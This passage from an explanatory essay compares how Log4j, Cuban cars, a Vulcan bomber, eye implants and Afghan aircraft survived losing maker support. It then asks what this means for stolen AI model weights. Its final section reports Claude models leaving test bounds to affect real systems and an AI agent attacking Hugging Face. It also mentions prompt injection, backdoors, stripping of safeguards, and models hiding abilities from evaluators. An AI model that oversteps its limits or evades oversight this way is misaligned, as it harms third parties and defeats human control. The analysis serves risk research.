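| Receiving logs from a messaging service | 18 January 2022 | 19 January 2022 | 1 day |
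| Viewing logs in a window | 18 January 2022 | 19 January 2022 | 1 day |
| Writing logs to a database | 18 January 2022 | 19 January 2022 | 1 day |

The two oldest flaws had been public for about two years, and anyone could have downloaded the code and fixed them in that time. Log4Shell seems to have provided the motivation to do so. Gülcü's experience with the library probably also helped, since he did not have to learn how it worked from its source code alone.

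The maintainers had no tested repair for the database flaw, so they first removed the feature. Two days later they restored it with a safer design by a contributor, Vladimir Sitnikov. Atlassian, a software company that maintains its own fork of Log4j 1, also fixed several flaws by removing the affected features. Removal works because many programs never use those features, but it wouldn't work for an essential part such as an aircraft's brakes.

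reload4j has also made mistakes. A release in November 2022 changed how the library finds other code, which caused problems for some users. One of them reported it, and a new release in March 2023 corrected it. In the meantime, anyone affected could go back to the earlier version.

The maintainers judged another flaw, disclosed in 2023, too minor to worry about. HeroDevs' *Apache Log4j Versions, EOL Dates, and Latest Releases (August 2026)* (2026) rates that flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity, but HeroDevs sells its own patched version of Log4j 1, so it benefits when users worry about flaws.

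Many users never switched from Log4j 1.2. In late 2023, the security company Veracode scanned 38,278 applications that used Log4j and found that 32 percent still had version 1.2, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Fifths of Log4j Apps Use Vulnerable Versions*. Many of these applications were not in danger because they did not use the faulty features. But as in the NHS before WannaCry, many organisations had not installed an available free fix.

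### Cuba's American cars

Cubans have kept American cars from the 1950s running for more than 60 years without the makers' help. The US embargo of 1962 stopped imports of new American cars, and the Cuban government tightly restricted car imports and sales, according to WTTW's *Keeping Cuba’s Classic Cars on the Road*, so most owners had no easy way to replace an old car. Havana Times cites experts who estimate that old American models make up nearly 30 percent of the island's vehicles.

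Cuban mechanics kept the bodies of old American cars but replaced much of the machinery. From the 1960s, Cuba imported many diesel cars from Europe and the Eastern Bloc, and Hackaday (2016) reports that mechanics used parts from these to convert the American cars. Later engines came from scrapped cars in Japan and South Korea. A writer for Digital Trends spent a week looking at old cars in Cuba and found only a few with any kind of American engine.

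Mechanics could do this without drawings because the cars are simple. A mechanic can see and measure most of the parts, and an engine from another maker will work if the mechanic can mount it and connect it to the gearbox. Fitting a different engine to an F-14 would have been harder.

The cars' survival does not show they are safe. Smithsonian Magazine describes home-made brake fluid containing detergent, rubbing alcohol and tree sap. Rubbing alcohol boils at about 80°C, while proper brake fluid withstands more than 200°C, so the brakes may fail on a long descent. Visitors also see only the cars that lasted, not the ones owners crashed or stripped for parts.

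### The last flying Vulcan

The Avro Vulcan was a British Cold War jet bomber. A charity, the Vulcan to the Sky Trust, restored XH558, the last one to fly, for air shows. According to Ingenia's *Return of the Vulcan*, the key step came in May 1999, when BAE Systems, which had inherited responsibility for the design, agreed to support the project.

From August 2005, design engineers at Marshall Aerospace approved repairs and substitute materials for the Vulcan XH558 and checked whether old systems could be safely removed, according to the International Council of Air Shows. The aircraft flew again in October 2007. In eight years it made 228 flights totalling 346 hours, according to Prins in *Vulcan's Final Farewell to Flight*. Flying it cost more than £2 million a year, according to 50SKYSHADES, which works out to roughly £46,000 per flight hour.

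In May 2015 the trust announced that the three companies acting as design authorities for XH558, including BAE Systems and the engine maker Rolls-Royce, would withdraw after that summer's air shows. British rules did not allow the aircraft to fly without them. 44 Squadron's *Au Revoir Vulcan XH558* stresses that the decision "was not about funding or parts supply". XH558 last flew on 28 October.

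The companies had technical reasons to stop supporting the Vulcan bomber XH558. It had flown over 10 percent more hours than any other Vulcan, so engineers had no more heavily used Vulcan from which to learn where cracks might appear next. The trust's engineering director said in BBC's *Last flying season for Vulcan bomber XH558* that it was becoming harder to know where to look for a possible failure. Rolls-Royce said it no longer had enough people with the right skills.

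Some enthusiasts disagreed, and The Aviationist's *10 Years Ago Today* (2025) describes the circumstances as still "hotly discussed". One commenter, quoted in EAA's *Stay Inspired*, argued that wing modifications in 2013 had given the aircraft at least six more years, that spare engines were plentiful and that other companies could have taken over. A new company might have satisfied the regulator, but it would have had even less experience of Vulcans. XH558 never crashed, so nobody knows whether the companies were right or too cautious.

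### Implants without a maker

Second Sight's Argus II gave some blind people a crude form of vision by sending signals from a camera to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people had received one, according to Fierce Biotech. The company began phasing it out in 2019, nearly went out of business, and by early 2022 no longer offered upgrades or repairs.

An Argus II can fail with little warning. According to Science Friday, Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped a few times and switched off while she was changing trains in New York. She could no longer see the patches of light and dark it had shown her.

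In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, the philosopher Sandberg compares Argus II eye implants to other "smart" devices that stop working when their makers stop supporting them. The owner of a broken smart speaker can buy another one, but an Argus II user would need surgery to remove or replace the part in the eye, and no other company made a compatible replacement.

The small number of users also made independent support expensive for each of them. Suppose a repair team costs €1 million a year. 0patch could pay for that team with 40,000 subscriptions at €25 each, but 350 implant users would have to pay nearly €2,900 each, plus the cost of making any parts.

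### Which conditions separate these cases?

The scores below are rough judgements, from 0 if a condition is missing to 2 if it is fully met.

| Condition | Windows with 0patch | Log4j 1 | Cuban cars | Vulcan XH558 | Argus II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to source code or drawings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Enough users to share the cost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal freedom to cooperate | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
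| Public fault reports | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistakes do limited harm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Access to the design seems to matter less than the number of users. 0patch and the Cuban mechanics managed without source code or drawings, while XH558 stopped flying even though its design authorities had worked on it for years. Mistakes also do less harm in the cases that succeeded. For example, a user can remove a bad micropatch without restarting the computer, while a pilot can't repair a broken wing in flight.

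Five cases are too few to show which of these two conditions matters more, because the technologies with few users were also the ones where mistakes were most dangerous. Iran's F-14s would score badly on both conditions, yet some flew for decades. A government can pay for a small fleet and accept risks that a civilian regulator would not. Israel even built its own version of the Mirage. A low score is therefore a better guide to what volunteers and small companies can manage than to what a state can do.

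### What can a secretive user do?

A secretive user can benefit from much of this work without contributing to it. Anyone can download reload4j, read Apache's list of unfixed flaws or study 0patch's explanations of its fixes. A single organisation with the source code can also maintain a library for its own use, as Atlassian has done with its fork, although Atlassian still learns about flaws from public reports.

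A secretive user does worse when a fault affects nobody else. Other users will probably report a fault in the standard version of a program, and the secretive user can wait for the fix. But if the fault occurs only in a version the secretive user has modified, nobody else will report it.

The user could report the fault under a false name. This would probably be safe for a common program like Log4j, but much riskier for rare equipment. After 2006 Iran was the only country flying F-14s, so even an anonymous question about a fault in flight would have pointed to Iran.

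Breaking the law removes some obstacles but creates others. Someone using a program illegally can copy and modify it without permission, but may struggle to hire specialists who fear prosecution, and cannot openly ask other users to share the cost. Someone willing to ignore the regulator could have kept flying XH558 after October 2015, but would have known even less about where to look for cracks.

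## How can lost support be told apart from a weak operator?

Researchers can only roughly separate the effects of lost support from those of a weak operator, because the two usually occur together. Countries and companies that lose a maker's help are often poor, badly regulated or at war, and any of these can raise failure rates. Four kinds of comparison help, but each can mislead, so a conclusion is safer when more than one supports it.

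| Comparison | Data it needs | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| One operator before and after the cut-off | Failures and flights for several years on both sides | A war, purge or change of regulator at the same time |
| Supported and unsupported types in one fleet | Failures and flights for each type | Differences in the types' age, complexity or work |
| Similar operators with and without an embargo | Full figures from countries with similar incomes, terrain and aircraft | Few good matches, missing data, or a ban that poor safety caused |
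| Accidents sorted by cause | Thorough, independent investigations | Lost evidence, or disagreement about which cause to count |

An embargo can also weaken an operator. If sanctions cut an airline's income and it then trains fewer mechanics, the resulting failures come from both the embargo and the operator's weakness. A researcher who compares that airline only with equally poor ones will leave out part of the harm the embargo did.

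### Before and after the cut-off

Comparing an operator before and after it lost the maker's support keeps its terrain, climate and habits roughly the same. But the event that ended support often changed other things too. Iran's revolution also drove out many F-14 pilots and technicians, and Russian airlines lost foreign regulators' oversight at almost the same time as they lost help from Boeing and Airbus.

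Timing can also mislead. Spare parts in stock may delay the damage for months or years, while safety improves elsewhere. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, cite an industry figure that the world's airline accident rate fell by 42 percent between 2000 and about 2011. An airline that had the average rate in 2000 and stayed at that rate would have ended up at 1.7 times the average.

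### Supported and unsupported aircraft in one fleet

If an airline loses support for only some of its aircraft, the others show what would probably have happened anyway. Suppose it flies two types, each with 10 incidents per 10,000 flights. After one maker withdraws support, the rate rises to 25 for that maker's aircraft and to 15 for the other type. Tired crews or poor management may explain the five extra incidents on the supported type, and they probably explain about five of the 15 extra incidents on the unsupported type. Lost support would then account for the remaining ten or so.

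This calculation assumes that general problems affect both types equally. This may be wrong if the airline moves its best mechanics to the unsupported aircraft or gives the supported ones more work. The comparison of Russian-built and foreign-made airliners in Russia depends on the same assumption.

### Countries with and without an embargo

Flying is more dangerous in poorer countries even where airlines can buy parts freely. Oster and colleagues report estimates by Barnett of the average risk of death on a scheduled flight from 2000 to 2007:

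| Barnett's group of countries | Risk of death per flight | Multiple of First World risk |
|---|---|---|
| First World | 1 in 14 million | 1 |
| Advancing | 1 in 2 million | 7 |
| Least developed | 1 in 800,000 | 17.5 |

Iran and Russia are both in the last group, which includes nearly every country missing from the other two lists. Differences this large, mostly unrelated to embargoes, could easily hide the effect of sanctions or be mistaken for it.

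A fair comparison should also match the airlines' finances and experience. According to Oster and colleagues, Savage found that new American airlines had worse safety records than established ones in the early 1990s. Some other researchers have found that financially stronger airlines tend to be safer, particularly among smaller carriers, but the results are mixed. Savage has argued that passengers can't easily tell which airlines are safer and so won't pay extra for safety, which leaves a poor airline little commercial reason to spend more on it.

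Missing data can make a dangerous region look safe. From 1990 to 2011, Africa's calculated death rate on scheduled domestic flights was 0.20 per million passengers, lower than Asia's 0.26, but it counted only 3 percent of the African passenger deaths. The other airlines that crashed had not reported how many passengers they carried. On international flights, Africa's rate counted about half of the deaths and was 2.89, compared with 0.15 for Western Europe.

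Poor safety can also cause a ban. In *What Causes Aviation Sanctions?*, Khairuddin, Sarmidi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 21 studies, of which nine concerned sanctions imposed over safety and four concerned political conflicts. Nearly all the studies were about flight bans, not bans on parts. A researcher who grouped all "sanctioned" airlines together would therefore include some that regulators had banned because they were already dangerous.

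### Accidents sorted by cause

Whether an accident is attributed to machines or people can depend on the rule used to classify its cause. If an engine fails during take-off and the crew handles the emergency badly, an investigator who treats the last failure to prevent the crash as its cause will attribute it to pilot error. Oster and colleagues instead treat whatever started the sequence as the cause, which here is the engine failure. The same crash could therefore count as evidence of a weak operator or as possible evidence of lost support.

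They applied their rule to 629 accidents outside the United States from 1990 to 2011, each of which killed at least one passenger. They also classified 26 accidents involving large American airlines. The middle columns show shares of the accidents whose cause they could identify:

| Region | Equipment failure | Pilot error | Cause unknown, as share of all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 35% | 29% | 18% |
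| Middle East and North Africa | 29% | 38% | 11% |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 23% | 49% | 6% |
| South America | 34% | 46% | 32% |
| Western Europe | 26% | 44% | 12% |
| Large American airlines | 31% | 27% | 0% |

Equipment failure started a fairly similar share of accidents in rich and poor regions, although poor regions had much higher accident rates. Poor regions therefore probably had higher rates of most kinds of accidents, including mechanical ones. For example, if equipment failure starts 30 percent of accidents in two countries, but one country has one accident per million flights and the other has ten, the second has ten times as many equipment accidents per flight.

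If missing parts were a country's main problem, equipment failures should make up an unusually large share of its accidents. Only one of Iran's seven deadliest airliner crashes began with a broken part, which doesn't fit that pattern. But even a perfect count of equipment failures would not measure lost support, since a pump may fail because the airline could not buy a new one or because a mechanic skipped an inspection.

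### Why a few accidents prove little

Suppose an airline normally has one fatal accident a year on average. It should have about four in four years, or eight if losing the maker's support doubles the risk. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* accidents when the expected number is λ:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

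With λ = 4, the chance of eight or more accidents is 5.1 percent, and the chance of nine or more is 2.1 percent. An analyst who will accept no more than a 5 percent risk of a false alarm must therefore see at least nine accidents before concluding that the risk has risen. But if the risk has doubled, λ is 8, and there is a 59 percent chance that the analyst will see eight accidents or fewer and miss the change.

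Counting for longer helps, and so does counting something more common:

| What the analyst counts | Expected if risk is unchanged | Number needed to pass the 5% test | Expected if risk doubles | Chance of missing the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 4 years | 4 | 9 | 8 | 59% |
| Accidents in 10 years | 10 | 16 | 20 | 16% |
| Incidents in 1 year | 20 | 29 | 40 | 3% |

Real tests are less powerful than this, because the analyst has to estimate the normal rate from past accidents, which are also few.

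Incident counts give a faster answer but depend on reporting. Suppose 40 incidents happen every year and staff report half of them. If a new manager persuades staff to report three-quarters, the recorded number rises from about 20 to about 30, even though the aircraft are no less safe. An analyst using the 5 percent test would then raise a false alarm about 60 percent of the time.

Reporting may be especially poor in embargoed countries. *How should we assess safety climate in aviation maintenance?* (Pilbeam, 2022) describes doctoral student Mohamed Ben Saed's interviews with maintenance engineers at an airline under sanctions in the Middle East or North Africa. The engineers described too little safety training, too few resources and a failure to report problems. Commercial pressure also weakened the airline's commitment to safety.

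A standard survey would have rated the airline's attitude to safety as weak, yet the interviews showed that individual engineers paid close attention to safety, especially aircraft safety. Pilbeam thinks that sanctions and national culture both affect the results of such surveys. For example, people who value family ties and harmony at work may be reluctant to report a colleague's mistake. The study covers only one airline, and engineers have reason to describe themselves as careful. Still, it suggests that sanctions can make an operator look weaker than its staff are, and that a low incident count may only mean that people are not reporting incidents.

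### The Afghan air force loses its mechanics

The Afghan air force was a weak operator with a lot of support. From 2010 the United States spent $8.5 billion on Afghanistan's military aviation, and American-funded contractors did most of the maintenance. SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by the American watchdog for spending in Afghanistan, found that the basic mechanics' course lasted 600 hours, though contractors had modelled it on programmes that took about 900. In 2019 the payroll system listed 1,538 people in maintenance posts, but about 1,100 of them either lacked certificates or were there only for record-keeping.

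Senior officials also misused aircraft. In early 2020, advisers classed 48 percent of flights by the Special Mission Wing, an elite unit, as misuse because they were general support work that the regular air force should have done.

In January 2021, American advisers judged that no Afghan aircraft type could stay effective in combat for more than a few months without contractors. That month, SIGAR's American inspectors sent the Pentagon a classified version of their audit and urged it to finish a plan for keeping up essential maintenance. In March, SIGAR's head, John Sopko, warned that the contractors' departure might do more damage than the withdrawal of American troops, as Janes (2021) reported.

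Most of the contractors left in May and June. SIGAR (2021) counted 409 in April and 101 in June, not including those working on the Mi-17. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly was 77 percent in April and May, then fell to 39 percent in June. For the AC-208, a light attack plane, it fell from 93 to 63 percent.

Comparing types within the fleet gives a rough test of whether Afghan skill made a difference. The second column comes from the audit and the others from SIGAR's July 2021 report:

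| Aircraft | Afghan share of maintenance, 2020 | Enough qualified Afghan mechanics? | Contractors, April to June 2021 | Met readiness target, April–June 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter | 30% or less | No | 198 to 56 | No |
| MD-530 attack helicopter | 30% or less | No | 106 to 26 | No |
| A-29 attack plane | 30% or less | No | 39 to 3 | No |
| C-130 transport plane | 30% or less | No | 25 to 4 | Yes |
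| C-208 light transport plane | 40% | Yes | 41 to 12, shared with AC-208 | No |
| AC-208 light attack plane | 40% | Yes | Shared with C-208 | Yes |
| Mi-17 transport helicopter | 95% | Yes | Unknown to 66 | Yes |

Two of the three aircraft types with enough Afghan mechanics met their targets, compared with one of the four without. This fits the idea that skilled operators cope better, but the evidence is weak. The C-130 met its target with the fewest qualified mechanics relative to its needs, while the fully staffed C-208 missed its target. The Mi-17 still had 66 contractors in June, more than any other type. The Black Hawk's readiness fell by 38 percentage points and the AC-208's by 30. But there were only ten AC-208s, so the eight-point difference amounts to less than one aircraft.

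The before-and-after comparison is more persuasive because the drop in readiness came soon after the contractors left. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*, said that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months, which agrees with the June figure of 61 percent. But 23 percent were already unready in April, so the withdrawal can explain at most the increase of 38 percentage points.

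The Taliban offensive was another cause. All types were flying at least 25 percent beyond their recommended maintenance intervals, and aircraft were returning with battle damage. Total flying hours hardly changed from the previous quarter, however. As some aircraft broke down, crews flew the others harder, which made those more likely to break down too.

The contractors were covering for the force's own weakness, so their departure did more harm than it would have done to a stronger operator. A hypothetical example shows why nobody can neatly divide the blame in such a case:

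| Share of aircraft ready to fly | With contractors | Without contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong operator | 85% | 75% |
| Weak operator | 75% | 40% |

Operator weakness alone causes a loss of 10 percentage points, and so does losing the contractors. Together they cause a loss of 45 points, 25 of which are lost only when both problems occur. Either better training or continued support could have prevented the loss of those 25 points.

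### The Taliban's captured aircraft

The Taliban have kept some of these aircraft flying with much less help. According to RFE/RL's *Taliban Effort To Resurrect Afghan Air Force Runs Into Turbulence*, the previous government had 131 airworthy aircraft just before it fell in August 2021. Crews flew about a quarter of the fleet to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, and departing Western forces disabled dozens more.

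Mitzer and Oliemans (2021) counted about 24 flyable helicopters in September 2021: about a dozen Mi-8s and Mi-17s, eight MD-530s and four Black Hawks. By 2023 the Taliban had about 50 working aircraft, according to Lukas Muller, a historian of Afghan air power who studied photos and videos. India TV News' *Afghanistan strikes ISIS bases in Pakistan* (2026) gives a total of 34, but that number comes from a ranking website that may count differently, so the fleet has not necessarily shrunk.

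Former government staff made much of this possible. Everstine reports in *Taliban Trying To Grow Nascent Air Force, Repair Aircraft Left Behind* that about 4,300 people from the old air force joined the Taliban. The Taliban claimed to have repaired about half of the damaged American-supplied aircraft. They were still repairing aircraft in October 2025, when they returned two Mi-17s and an MD-530 to service, according to Militarnyi's *Taliban Restored Mi-17 and MD-530 Helicopters* (2025).

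The Taliban use the Mi-17 more than any other helicopter, and it is also the one Afghan mechanics knew best. That again suggests local skill matters. But the Mi-17 is common around the world, so its parts are probably easier to find without American help.

The Taliban have had too few recorded accidents to show how dangerous their aircraft have become. RFE/RL counted at least five verified accidents between August 2021 and May 2023, all involving helicopters and probably all due to pilot error. In the last, an MD-530 hit an electricity pylon and two pilots died. A count of five is consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from about two to 12 accidents over such a period. Nobody has published the flying hours needed to compare the accident rate with the previous government's.

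Even pilot error may partly reflect lost support. In 2022, a Black Hawk crashed on a training flight over Kabul, killing three people. A US Navy pilot interviewed in Task & Purpose's *Lack of training, maintenance likely led to Taliban pilot crashing Black Hawk* (2022) pointed to both training and maintenance. Afghan pilots had learned to fly on American-funded courses abroad, and the Taliban lost access to both those courses and the contractors' repairs.

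## Which of these lessons carry over to stolen AI model weights?

A thief of model weights would escape most of the problems that wore down Iran's and Russia's aircraft fleets, because a file doesn't wear out and anyone can copy it exactly. The thief would still lack the developer's corrections and fault reports, which would probably matter more the longer the model stayed in use. Nobody has measured how a stolen model's failure rate changes after the theft, and nobody seems to have published a comparison with embargoed aircraft, so the one made here is an inference from the older cases.

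### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented up to December 2025. No confirmed theft of a leading model seems to have become public since then. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a developer might not notice a theft, a government would be unlikely to announce one, and the same report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

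eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a different kind of copying. American agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models by distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale and training another model on them. A company that does this never gets the weights. It ends up with a model that its own engineers trained, so its position is more like China's with the WS-10 engine than Iran's with the F-14.

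Three older leaks are closer to the case of stolen weights. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model soon appeared online. Within days, hobbyists were running the model at home with free software they already had for Stable Diffusion, the public model that NovelAI had adapted. The NovelAI leak looks like a theft of weights, so the safety report's statement probably holds only for larger models.

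In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. By mid-March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 training a version to follow instructions. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that a customer's employee had leaked it and that it was an old model.

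Outsiders got all three models working without the developers' help, whereas the physicists Collins studied could not build a working laser from written instructions. But the outsiders already knew the designs, because Meta had published LLaMA's, and NovelAI and Mistral had built on public models. A thief would probably have more trouble running a leading closed model. The leaks also provide little evidence about reliability over time, because users soon moved on to newer models such as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023.

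### Open-weight models as a comparison group

Open-weight models provide many more examples of people running a model without its developer's help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was downloaded over three million times a month from one website. OpenAI cannot update or withdraw those copies. Users have also removed the safeguards from thousands of open-weight text models, so many people can evidently modify a model as well as run it.

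These users are still much better off than a thief would be:

| | Boeing in Russia | Open-weight model | Stolen closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it wear out? | Yes | No | No |
| Has the maker published how to run it? | Only to customers | Usually | No |
| Can users discuss faults openly? | Partly | Yes | No |
| Can users get the next version? | Rarely | Usually, free | Only by another theft |

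An open-weight model therefore meets most of the conditions that helped volunteers maintain Log4j, such as many users and public fault reports, while a stolen closed model meets few of them. A stolen model is thus unlikely to work better for a thief than open-weight models work for equally skilled people who run them alone.

### Parts and exact copies

Iran's F-14 fleet shrank because each flying aircraft used up parts. A model's weights don't wear out with use, and a thief can run as many copies as the available computers allow. The computers do wear out, but they are common products, and replacing them doesn't require the AI developer's help.

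Model weights are also easier to copy. Soviet engineers had to recalculate much of the B-29's structure because their metal came in different thicknesses, while a computer reproduces every number in a file. The leaked Mistral model is a partial exception, because its numbers had been rounded to save memory and users could not recover the lost precision.

Bad copies could still reach people who get the weights second-hand. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes through many hands, someone along the way may add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Someone who buys weights from a thief is in much the same position as a Russian airline buying parts from an unknown broker. The developer could check the file in seconds by comparing it with the original, but the buyer can't realistically ask the developer to do that.

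### Missing corrections

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while people trying to trick it keep finding new ways to do so. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page obeys them instead of its user. If the developer trains its model to resist a new version of this trick, the stolen copy remains vulnerable.

The thief may be more vulnerable to attacks than the last users of Windows XP, whom attackers largely ignored because there were so few of them. A stolen copy may be rare, but the developer's version of the same model may have millions of users, so attackers have good reason to study it. An attack that works on the developer's version will probably work on the stolen one too.

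How much this matters depends on what the thief does with the model. An agent that reads email and web pages is exposed to attackers every day, but a model on an isolated computer rarely is. The thief has one advantage over someone running unpatched Windows. An AI developer updates the model on its own servers, so attackers cannot compare the old and new versions to find the hole, as they can with a published patch.

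The model's uses also change. A model that learned to program from data up to January will not know about changes made to a software library in June. The thief can partly make up for this by letting the model search current documents, which is much easier than modernising a fighter jet's radar.

Some corrections introduce faults, as Airbus's flight-control update apparently did. Casper and colleagues report that after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A thief who had copied only the updated version could not have done that, though one who had copied the model before the update would never have had the fault.

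A skilled thief could also correct the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Stanford's researchers adapted LLaMA this way. But fine-tuning for one purpose can change other behaviour, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards. A developer can check for such changes with a large collection of tests, which a thief who took only the weights would have to build from scratch.

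### Fault reports

As with aircraft, the maker sees rare faults much sooner than a single user does. If a model makes a certain dangerous mistake in one in ten million conversations, a developer with a billion conversations a month will have about 100 cases in that time, though it may notice only some of them. A thief with 100,000 conversations a month will encounter the mistake about once every eight years.

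Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for misbehaviour in roughly 481 million records of what its models had done in training, testing and other work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A thief with only the weights could not have made this search, because the weights do not contain the records.

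But a thief can look for faults on purpose, which an airline can do only to a limited extent. Testing a model to failure uses computing time but damages nothing. At the price RAND reported, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, ten million test conversations of a thousand tokens each would cost less than $50,000. It is harder to decide what to test and to recognise a dangerous answer among ten million.

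### How much do developers know?

An aircraft maker's engineers can judge a dent because they designed the part, but training sets a model's individual weights automatically, and the developer then studies the result from outside, much as a customer might. The developer therefore has less engineering judgement to offer than an aircraft maker, so a thief loses less by going without it than an airline does when it loses the maker's support.

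Incidents in 2026 showed that the developers' knowledge was incomplete. Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and connected to the real internet. Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 records. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August, while gathering records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

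Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames failures in the company's security procedures and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents about earlier models but had not managed to remove them. A thief running stolen weights would therefore not be missing a fix for these faults, because Anthropic didn't have one either.

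OpenAI had a similar surprise. In July 2026 an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. DW reports that the agent turned out to be running on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

Outside reviewers are also unsure how well developers understand their models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers, from METR, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on what Anthropic had written.

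Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reasons for doubt, including that the company's models may be better than it believes at hiding abilities or noticing when they are being tested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also differed from Anthropic on the models' capabilities, finding it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

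Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, saying there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

These gaps weaken the argument from precedent, but they don't remove it. Anthropic overlooked an incident for about seven months, but eventually found it, told the affected organisations and changed its procedures. A thief would start with less knowledge and have fewer ways to learn more. The developer also has records of how it trained the model and which changes failed, which are its closest equivalent to an aircraft maker's test results.

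### Protection that stays on the developer's servers

Some of a commercial model's safeguards are separate from its weights. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous requests. The developer also watches for suspicious patterns and can close a user's account. Someone who copies only the weights does not get these safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes filters along with a model, users can trivially turn them off.

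The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The model worked normally without them, which shows how separate the classifiers are from the model. The episode also shows that a developer's protection can have large gaps, so the difference between a stolen model and a supported one is smaller than the developer's list of safeguards might suggest.

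A thief may be glad to lose a model's filters, whereas an embargoed airline still wants its missing brakes and warning systems, so aircraft are not a close parallel. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview about RAND's research, Nevo says that once attackers have the weights they can also train away the guardrails inside the model, so that "there's almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing it. The failure rate could rise sharply on the first day if failure means giving a harmful answer to a stranger's request, but it may even fall if failure means not doing what the operator wants.

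### Who is harmed when it fails?

Russian airlines grounded many faulty aircraft. An airline has strong reasons to be careful, since a crash kills its own crew and passengers and destroys an expensive machine. When a criminal uses a stolen model for fraud or hacking, most of the harm falls on other people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that such users would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that make companies careful. They would probably keep using a faulty model as long as it remained useful.

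Some failures would hurt the thief, however. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests in which it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking exercise, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A thief might well run a stolen model in the same way, and if it did this, it could lead investigators to the thief.

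Developers may also be able to recognise their own models. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious public service. Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark. A government that wanted to hide its theft would therefore have good reason to watch the model closely and keep it away from the public, but it would then have fewer users to find faults.

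Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses. Two engines of the same type share design flaws too, but they wear differently. Suppose a thief uses a second copy of a model to check the first, and each makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of cases. If the mistakes were independent, both copies would fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the second copy misses half of the first one's mistakes because it has the same weaknesses, a mistake will get through once in 200 cases. The developer has the same problem with its own copies, though it can replace all of them at once when it finds a fault.

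### How long would a stolen model stay in use?

Iran kept its F-14s for so long because it could not buy anything better. A stolen model would probably have rivals within months. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If the gap is nine months, a thief who takes a new model on its release date has about nine months before an equally capable one is free to download. After that, the thief may be better off with the free model, because other people will find its faults.

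New models are also arriving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it was significantly uncertain about the evidence, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version. If the estimate is right, a stolen copy of an Anthropic model falls behind its successors about twice as fast as it would have in that earlier period.

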